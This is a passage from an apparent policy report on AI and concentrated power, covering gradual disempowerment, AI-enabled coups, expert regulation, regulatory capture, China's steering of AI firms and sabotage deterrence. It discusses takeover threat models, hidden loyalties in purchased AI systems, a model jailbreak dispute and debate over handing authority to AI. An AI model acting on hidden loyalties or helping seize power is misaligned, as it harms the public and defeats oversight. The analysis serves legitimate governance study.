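Simulations of the slow route depend heavily on their assumptions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions relying on AI lose 8 percent of their own capacity each year, a rate taken from studies of outsourcing and lost skills. At that rate, an institution would lose half its capacity in a little over eight years if nothing replaced the loss. The paper also tests rates from 3 percent, at which losing half would take about 23 years, to 15 percent, at which it would take about 4. A forum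 post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, puts the chance that present trends lead to stable autocracy above 50 percent and suggests that the time to prevent it runs out around 2027. Its writer expects parts of the model to be wrong, and such a precise date deserves little weight.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for a more basic assumption, that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. An economic crash, a serious accident or a change of government could interrupt either process. South Korea's lawmakers needed only a few hours to reverse martial law, and a slow loss of influence leaves years to react, though it may never become obvious to everyone at once, as martial law did.

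### What still stands in the way

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a plot in the United States would have to overcome several barriers at once. Courts can rule against the Pentagon, as Judge Lin did. The states run elections, have their own police and can sue a frontier company, as California has. Soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders. Several rival companies have comparable models, and none would gain from another seizing power.

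But most of these barriers depend on people. Courts need officials to carry out their rulings, and a soldier's duty to disobey protects nobody if a machine has replaced the soldier. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor, argues in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could concentrate power in the presidency through new emergency powers, almost perfect law enforcement and control of information, among other routes. In a passage quoted by DiNapoli (2026), Rozenshtein says that the real limit on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". No president has ever had enough loyal, competent staff to direct everything the government does.

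This argument is probably too dismissive of the constitution, since people often refuse an order because they believe it is illegal. Lawmakers climbed fences to reach South Korea's parliament because their vote had legal force. But the argument does identify a real danger, which is that a government could keep every law it has today and still remove much of the protection those laws provide by automating the jobs of the people who apply them. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to take over federal jobs sooner or later, whichever party is in office.

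The danger would remain even if the state kept its distance from AI companies. A government with no access to frontier models and no experts who understand them would struggle to notice a hidden loyalty in the systems it bought, or to resist a company that controlled something the government depended on. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a case in which officials still sign the decisions but AI infrastructure determines their options. The paper calls this kind of consolidation more plausible than a coup.

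If advanced AI were widely available, more people could resist a would-be dictator, but more could also use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor wide access is automatically safe, and that anyone predicting catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain why the usual means of correcting it would fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offer such an explanation for coups, arguing that strikes, resignations and mutinies lose their force when rulers no longer need the people involved. Their argument depends on AI being able to do those people's jobs reliably, without supervision and under attack. Plotters would also have to trust the AI, and 80,000 Hours notes that people who fear it might turn on them have a good reason not to rely on it for a coup.

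## Can experts govern AI and still answer to the public?

Somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and few voters or legislators could do it without help. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that citizens know too little about distant affairs to direct them, so governments need independent specialists to establish the facts. The philosopher John Dewey replied in 1927 that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if a shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

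### The case for leaving it to specialists

The central question in the Fable 5 dispute was whether the jailbreak gave users anything they couldn't get from other public models. To answer this technical question, somebody had to try similar attacks on several models and judge how much the responses would help a hacker. A congressional committee could have ordered that test but could not have carried it out.

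Some decisions also have to be made quickly. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025 and now works for OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October 2026 that he expected AI incidents to get worse. He expected much of AI governance to "be built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). A legislature that takes a year to pass a bill cannot decide within hours whether to switch off a model, so somebody else must already have that power.

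Some of the evidence has to stay secret, at least for a while. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes many security flaws that AI systems had just found in the internet's core infrastructure. Publishing the details before engineers had repaired the flaws would have helped attackers. Companies hold most of the other evidence, because only they can see how a model behaved during training.

Democracies already delegate technical decisions to experts. In the United States, Congress wrote the standard a new drug must meet, and specialists at the Food and Drug Administration decide whether each drug meets it.

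In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) called it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. His doubt is a good reason to want more competent government, but it gives little support for handing power to technologists, because it also applies to the systems they run.

### What expertise cannot settle

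Suppose every expert agrees that delaying a model for a year would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people from 2 percent to 1 percent. They also agree that the delay would hold back a treatment that would save 100,000 patients. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, because 1 percent of 10 million is 100,000. Some people would save the patients, who will certainly die otherwise. Others would delay the model, because a disaster would kill people who never accepted the risk. Both sides accept the same numbers, so more expertise can't settle their disagreement.

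Congress could make that choice and leave the calculations to specialists, but the two are hard to separate. For example, engineers could estimate whether a model crosses the 50-casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, but setting it at 50 is a judgement about how much harm justifies stopping a product.

Specialists may also worry about different things from everyone else. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. An agency staffed mainly by researchers who study runaway agents might put most of its effort into the danger from agents. That might be the right choice, but the public would need to know enough about the agency's work to challenge it.

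### Eisenhower's second warning

In his farewell address on 17 January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower famously warned about the "military-industrial complex", the alliance of armed forces and arms makers. He then turned to research, which had become so expensive that the government paid for more and more of it. He feared that federal money would come to dominate scholars, and that public policy could become the "captive of a scientific-technological elite".

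Eisenhower relied on scientists. He appointed a full-time science adviser after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and his advisers helped him resist inflated claims about Soviet missiles. The physicist Herbert York, who worked for him, later recalled asking whom he had in mind when he warned of a "scientific-technological elite". Eisenhower named Wernher von Braun and Edward Teller, who campaigned for bigger rockets and more powerful bombs. By York's account, then, Eisenhower was worried about experts who advise the government to buy what they want to build.

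The leaders of frontier companies are in a similar position, because the people who understand the models best also want to train larger ones. But the federal government's share of American research and development funding has fallen from about two-thirds in 1961 to about a fifth today. Academics who study frontier AI now often depend on companies for computing power and access to models, so the companies may have more influence over them than the government does.

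### A regulator that was also a promoter

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to put nuclear weapons and research under civilian control. The president appointed its five commissioners with the Senate's approval, and a joint committee of Congress supervised them, often in secret. At first, only the government could own reactors. A 1954 law let private companies build them under licence and made the commission responsible for both encouraging a nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards.

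These jobs soon came into conflict. In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a new type of reactor, the Enrico Fermi, about 30 miles from Detroit. In June the commission's own safety panel advised that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission refused to publish the advice and issued a construction permit in August. Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the commission because the companies would still have to prove the reactor safe before running it. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

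The commission had specialists who gave cautious advice, but commissioners who wanted the industry to grow could set that advice aside more easily because the public couldn't read it.

Openness later helped correct the commission. In 1971 small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheated reactor core. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, critics questioned the commission's staff, and some of its own scientists admitted they shared the doubts. The commission then tightened its rules. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate agency. But after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a presidential inquiry still found traces of the old promotional attitude in the new regulator.

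The Commerce Department has a similar mix of jobs today. It promotes American business, tests frontier models and runs the export controls that stopped Fable 5. If the government owned shares in AI companies, it would also have a financial interest in them. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which could refuse a licence, the Commerce Department's testers can't stop a release. This limits both the harm they could do if they came to favour the industry and the good they can do now.

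### Could AI have a central bank?

People who favour expert rule can point to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a more successful example. Its officials can raise interest rates shortly before an election, which most politicians would prefer to avoid. Voters tolerate this partly because Congress has set the bank's goals and can question its officials about the results.

| Feature | Federal Reserve | Federal AI bodies in December 2026 |
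|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Congress requires it to pursue maximum employment and stable prices | No statute defines when a frontier model is safe enough |
| Measurable goal | Inflation of 2 percent a year | None |
| Hearings | The chair testifies to Congress twice a year | No fixed schedule |
| Records | Minutes after three weeks, full transcripts after about five years | Many test results are classified or confidential |
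| Independence | Governors serve 14-year terms | The Super Intelligence Force answers to the president and his chief of staff |

The measurable goal would be the hardest of these to copy. In June 2022, American consumer prices were 9.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Anyone could see that the Federal Reserve had missed its target, and its chair had to explain why. An AI regulator has no such number, so a year without a disaster could be the result of good regulation or luck.

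OpenAI has suggested a possible common measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". If a model always gave the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model would score lower.

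Perplexity could help companies agree on when a model has become more capable, provided they all tested their models on the same text and none had trained on it. But it does not measure danger. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how honestly they behave or how easily a criminal could misuse them, so perplexity alone would be a poor basis for regulating AI.

The Federal Reserve also has a fairly narrow job, and Congress keeps control of taxes and spending. Decisions about frontier AI affect employment, war, policing and what people read. A body that only certified whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be much easier to defend than one with authority over all of these areas.

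### Has the industry captured its overseers?

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, and it can happen without bribery. Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who explained in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance has to rely on the existing companies and gradually starts to treat their interests as the public's.

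The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, is a well-known example. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to join the main scheduled airlines and approved none. President Carter put Kahn in charge of the board in 1977. Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would help passengers, and Congress agreed.

The evidence of capture in AI includes political donations, such as the Brockmans' $25 million to a committee aligned with Trump. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other donors put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against strict AI regulation. But some of the industry's money goes to the other side, including the $20 million Anthropic gave in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

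People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data, before he became the president's science adviser in 2025. Tarun Chhabra went from Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic. Paul Christiano started as a researcher at OpenAI, later led safety work at the government's AI Safety Institute, and now sits on OpenAI's foundation. An official who hopes to work for a frontier company has a reason not to annoy it, especially when it pays far more than the government. But if the law forbade such moves, few people in government would have ever trained a frontier model.

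None of this has reliably protected the companies. Despite Brockman's donation, the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the company. Officials also dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. The donations and job moves are good evidence that the industry has access to officials, but much weaker evidence that it controls them.

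The testers' dependence on companies is more worrying. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily, so a company that it embarrassed could stop. This gives its staff a reason to keep their criticism private and mild, even if nobody asks them to. Bank examiners don't have this problem because a bank can't lawfully turn them away. The auditors under the White House accord may have a similar problem, since the companies hire them. No case of softened results has come to light, but one would be hard to detect while the results stay confidential.

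### What the public wants

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI several times in autumn 2026. The Straits Times reported results from Reuters/Ipsos. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarised a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys, including one by the Pew Research Center. The table paraphrases the questions.

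| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | Do you worry that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% yes |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | Would it be good to slow AI development? | 55% yes |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about 25% right |
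| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Which party do you trust to do a better job on AI? | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% not at all |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
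| Pew, in Roser's comparison of 16 November | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% a middle answer |

Most Americans distrust the companies, but they don't necessarily trust the government to take over. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, and the largest group trusted neither party. But about eight in ten thought the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The table includes no question about whether the state should own or command AI companies, so the answers give little support to nationalization.

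Roser points out that wording affects survey results. People often choose a middle answer when offered one, which lowers the share with a positive view. Even so, all five surveys he compared found more negative views of AI than positive ones. Quinnipiac's 86 percent is fairly persuasive because the question mentioned a drawback, slower development. But respondents could have taken "independent" to mean independent of the companies, the president or both. The public clearly wants outside experts to set standards but has not said who should appoint them.

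### The market's answer, and what it leaves out

Thierer would rather keep power away from both officials and their experts. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, because thousands of people can try things and fail. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts that a licensing board would have picked them. He also thinks central control would encourage companies to put their effort into pleasing politicians.

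He worries most about speech. In his essay for the R Street Institute, he describes how the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. Officials with similar power over AI companies could press them to change what their models tell people. He also notes that the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. Officials willing to use a golden share to overrule a steel company's business decisions might well use one to influence a model's answers.

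Judge Lin's finding that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them supports part of this argument. But markets have the same weakness as the liability that Zuckerberg relies on, because no company can lose more than it is worth. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, more than the company would earn, so the release is bad for society. But if the company is worth $1.4 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1.4 billion, so it would still make money, on average, from the release.

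Compulsory insurance might correct this if insurers would cover the full damage, but they refused to for nuclear power. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover for each reactor. Congress added $500 million of public money and barred claims above the combined amount, which was 8 percent of the estimated damage.

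Thierer accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, but he objects to licensing and extensive reviews. His airline example helps the case for safety rules. When Congress abolished control of fares and routes, it left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety, and airlines still cannot fly without its approval. A government can let companies compete on price and products while requiring them to pass a safety test. The remaining disagreement is about whether officials would use an AI safety test only for safety.

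### Should AI itself make the decisions?

Some people in the industry expect that human experts will eventually lose this authority too. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to someone building AI at a large company who thought superintelligence would end up ruling people, and who did not want this but saw no alternative. Ball calls this attitude the "silent consensus" and rejects it. He argues that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

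The argument became public in late November. Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars and say that people should drive much less if statistics show that machines drive more safely. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well.

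Amodei responded on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even if another system would be more efficient. He opposes letting AI govern society, but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

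He also accepts that society may want limits on AI that builds its own successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say what the limit should be. Claude was already writing over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

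SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Altman worried in August that a handful of companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a say. In November he called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea". On 30 November he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They still want to build smarter AI, as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explains. They propose that companies agree on limits and go beyond each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

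Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He did not name Anthropic.

All three men say publicly that they want people to stay in charge. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. The accusation is partly fair, since OpenAI and Meta are also automating more and more work. But OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position.

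Amodei's distinction works well for cars, because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths per mile is better and anyone can check the figures. It works less well inside government, where an AI system that decides a disability claim from start to finish completes a task but also exercises the state's power over a person. If it decided every claim in the country, officials could truthfully say that AI only carries out tasks, even if nobody in the agency still knew how to judge a claim.

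Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the companies' attempt to build machines that replace people, so praising democracy does not make the project democratic. Voters did not approve most earlier technologies in advance either, but few inventors expected theirs to change society so much. Altman and Brockman accept that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. As Constantin notes, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Unless Congress settles those questions or appoints somebody to do so, the companies' leaders will keep answering them.

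## How do China and other countries divide power between AI companies and the state?

Private companies such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Alibaba build China's best AI models and compete fiercely with one another. However, the Communist Party could take them over far more easily than an American president could take over OpenAI. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering", in which officials have so many ways to influence a company that they seldom need to own it.

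### How China steers its companies

| Tool | What it lets officials do |
|---|---|
| Model registration | Keep a chatbot from the public until it passes tests |
| Party channels | Tell a company privately what the leadership wants |
| Small special stakes | Appoint a director |
| Procurement | Choose whose models state bodies use |
| Computing power | Decide who can rent state-built data centres |
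| Export controls | Stop a company from transferring technology abroad |
| Travel permission | Keep researchers in the country |

Model registration grew out of China's wish to control information. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traces the system to rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic images and audio in 2022, and generative AI in 2023. Before launching a public chatbot, a company must test it and file the results with the internet regulator. The technical standard for these tests requires at least 90 percent of sampled answers to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. Registration gives Chinese officials a power over releases that American officials lack, but the tests mostly cover what a model tells people, not whether it can break into computers.

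The Communist Party also has branches inside most large private companies, and its leaders meet with founders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025. In a few companies, the state holds something like the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

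China's Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, promises private companies fair access to markets and protection from unlawful fines. It also affirms the Communist Party's leadership. The Cairo Review sees the law as a sign that officials know they need private companies. But Chinese courts answer to the party, so a company in Anthropic's position could not expect a judge to overrule the defence ministry.

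The "AI Plus" policy steers companies by creating demand. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials have also pressed state-owned companies to build more data centres, and the latest five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing power. American export controls keep advanced chips scarce in China, so access to the state's computing power can be a valuable reward for a cooperative company.

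On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. Other listed technologies would need a licence. Anything already public, such as a published open-weight model, is exempt.

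Foreigners could still use any Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls apply when a company transfers the underlying technology or installs it on servers abroad. The draft is therefore strictest about access that China could not later withdraw.

An account affiliated with state television says DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). If every new open-weight release needs this step, Chinese officials will have a say over the free models that do most to limit American companies' market power.

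### Does control cost China talent and speed?

The Cairo Review describes a "paradox of control". Chinese officials can make a company cooperate, but they can't order it to stay at the frontier, which takes talented engineers, quick decisions and freedom to experiment.

The best evidence that state steering slows companies down comes from DeepSeek. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek kept running into technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and missed its planned launch. Content rules have caused less disruption. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* reports that some major platforms suspended human-like role-play features while they reviewed new requirements.

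Manus, which makes an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports, is a more ambiguous case. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until summer 2025, when it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials then blocked the deal on national security grounds, and in August 2026 Manus was becoming independent again (ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

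China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) attributes Manus's departure from China to American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies. Moving to Singapore did not put Manus out of the Chinese government's reach, which may persuade some founders to stay in China and others to leave before they have built anything there.

Since early 2026, Chinese officials have also required some leading AI specialists at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies to get permission before travelling abroad. In September Bloomberg reported that the requirement now covered some executives' spouses and children, even for short trips, though it is not a blanket ban (黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*). Bloomberg also suggested that specialists with global ambitions may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave (InternetUA (2026), in *Побоюються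 витоку технологій*). This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that more of them are leaving.

American visa rules and security reviews add to the problem. Li, a specialist at the RSIS school of international studies in Singapore, thinks that famous researchers will still find ways to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers will move less. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li says that the "tacit layer" stops moving, meaning the practical knowledge that people rarely write down.

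So far these problems have not crippled the industry. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones despite having fewer advanced chips, and DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from two private Chinese companies, Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The chip shortage probably explains more of the remaining gap than Chinese officials' interference does.

China's leaders might still take over a company if it became indispensable and resisted their guidance, or if a war over Taiwan began. The Cairo Review adds a serious AI accident, an American breakthrough, and companies moving their computing abroad as possible causes. Even then, it expects China to tighten licensing and require companies to give the government access before taking them over. It sees a risk that China will gradually steer companies too heavily, and that the United States will rush into a takeover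 after a crisis.

### How each side sees the other's companies

Chinese analysts have plenty of evidence for treating American frontier companies as part of a weapons programme. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China, and a former director of the agency sits on OpenAI's board. Company leaders compare AI to nuclear weapons, and Dario Amodei has argued that democracies should use AI to keep an advantage over authoritarian rivals.

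The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts saw the government's punishment of Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms as evidence that the companies are not independent, though the refusal itself could have suggested that they are. It expects the analysts to see the order against Fable 5 in the same way, as a security agency's decision rather than a safety measure.

American analysts often assume that China has effectively nationalized its AI companies. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that those companies are deeply involved in China's military industry. But in June 2025 a senior State Department official accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because both governments keep such work secret.

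Defenders of closer ties between the US government and AI companies reply that such ties would change little, because Chinese planners already assume that the companies work for the state. This is partly right, since few people in Beijing would believe the relationship had ended even if the US government cancelled its AI contracts. A government with real authority over its companies could also make promises to China on their behalf, which the United States can't reliably do now.

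But a Chinese planner can believe that OpenAI helps American spies without believing that the United States is about to gain permanent military dominance. The second belief would become much more reasonable if the US government merged the companies, moved their best researchers to a guarded site and announced that it meant to beat China.

### Would a bid for dominance invite sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a country tried to build superintelligence first in order to dominate the others, its rivals would attack the project before it succeeded. They would have reason to do so because they would be in grave danger either way. If the country lost control of the AI, every country would be at risk, and if it kept control, it could threaten its rivals' survival. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google,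 and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI before he joined Meta.

Rival states could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. They hope the threat alone will stop anyone from trying for an AI monopoly. To keep the stand-off stable, they recommend that governments tell each other how they would escalate, let rivals see more of what happens in data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

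A rough calculation shows how joining AI companies to the state could affect whether a rival attacks. Suppose Chinese leaders put the harm from American dominance at 100 and the harm to China from launching an attack at 10, and an attack would succeed half the time. Attacking is worthwhile if they think the American effort has more than a 20 percent chance of achieving dominance, because half of 20 percent of 100 is 10. Merging the American companies into a state project might raise their estimate from 15 percent to 25 percent, which would make an attack worthwhile.

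The merger could also mean China would lose more by attacking, since damaging a US government site looks more like an act of war than damaging a company's data centre. If that loss doubled to 20, Chinese leaders would need to see a 40 percent chance of dominance before attacking. State control can both strengthen a rival's motive and protect the project, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

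The history of sabotage gives the argument only moderate support. Barnett and Scher point to Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and to American cyber sabotage of the programmes in Iran (with Israel) and North Korea. In each case the target was already at war with the saboteur or much weaker than it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Given that restraint, China might well hold back from attacking a nuclear superpower now.

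The threat also works only while each side can see what the other is building and can damage it, as Barnett and Scher note. Better AI could take away the ability to do that damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's dominance and starting a war. Strong security, one of the main arguments for a single project, might therefore make the stand-off more dangerous.

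### Countries without leading companies

Most countries have no frontier company to steer, so they are trying to buy some independence. Kalash describes how Gulf states invest through their sovereign wealth funds and how India gives its developers public money and computing power. In return, India may reportedly take a small stake in one of those developers, Sarvam AI.

The European Union is building public computing centres, which it calls AI factories and gigafactories. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, roughly what the world spends on AI chips and data centres in two weeks. The centres could help European researchers and start-ups and could run open-weight models for hospitals or ministries, but they won't put Europe at the frontier by themselves.

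Europe has more influence as a market. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand safety information about the most capable models sold there and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. A company can avoid this by not selling a model in Europe, but it would lose many customers. The law can't give Europeans access to a model that the US government has told a company to withhold.

Britain is relying on expertise and diplomacy. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims:

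- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also offered other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute, which could be useful to governments without their own specialists. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most. But Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent, and neither superpower has to accept a British proposal.

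Developing countries told the United Nations in September that they want a larger part in writing the rules for AI (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, because a slowdown designed by the leading countries could also preserve their lead. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. A treaty would give smaller countries a formal say, but it would bind the United States and China only if they joined.

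### Depending on decisions in Washington

The order against Fable 5 showed other countries what this dependence could look like. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model, but American law gave Britain no say in the order. Taken literally, the ban on foreign nationals covered even the British testers.

A closer partnership between the US government and the companies would lead to more decisions of this kind. If American agencies had first claim on computing power in a crisis, a hospital in Kenya that used an American model could lose its service. The patients can't vote in American elections, and Kenya's government would have little to bargain with. Safeguards can also exclude people in other countries. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance, for example, protected only Americans.

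Competition among American companies wouldn't solve this, because the same export laws apply to all of them. An allied partnership like the one Belfield proposes would give some friendly governments a vote, but most developing countries would still have none.

The easiest alternative is to download a Chinese open-weight model, which the US government can't withdraw. But a country still needs chips to run one, and the best chips are mostly American designs. It would also need Chinese officials to keep approving new releases, or its model would soon be out of date.

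## What arrangements could coordinate AI without concentrating power?

A government needs authority over developers to slow a race between them, and whoever holds that authority could abuse it. Several proposals try to solve this by dividing the work, the votes or the veto power. Each arrangement has to reduce racing, protect models from theft, stop its own leaders from abusing the models, and win enough political support to be adopted.

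| Design | Who trains the largest models | Who must approve the next step | Who else can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single project with built-in limits | One government project | An expert board that Congress creates | Any engineer or the president can halt training |
| Split training | One closely watched body | That body for the base model, each company for its own products | Whoever monitors the body |
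| International project | Companies under contract to a group of governments | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding countries | Founding countries, through kill switches |
| Public AI | Public agencies and private companies, separately | Each developer for its own models | A regulator that treats the companies like utilities |
| Licensed companies | Several private companies | An independent regulator | Courts and Congress |

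### A single project with limits built in

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has already taken charge of AGI development and asks how to make the project less dangerous. The paper takes no position on whether the government should take charge.

Congress would create a civilian board of specialists in AI risk. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but the AI board's decisions would be binding.

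The engineers would have to stop at four kinds of checkpoint: before training starts, after its first main stage, before staff use the model for research, and whenever the model would gain access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, they would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

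Between checkpoints, any engineer who thought a model was becoming dangerous could halt its training, much as any Toyota assembly worker can stop the production line. The engineer might have an hour to justify the halt to separate audit and risk teams, and a longer halt would need more senior approval. For less urgent worries, staff could take a dispute to a three-person panel outside their chain of command and stay anonymous by having someone else argue the case.

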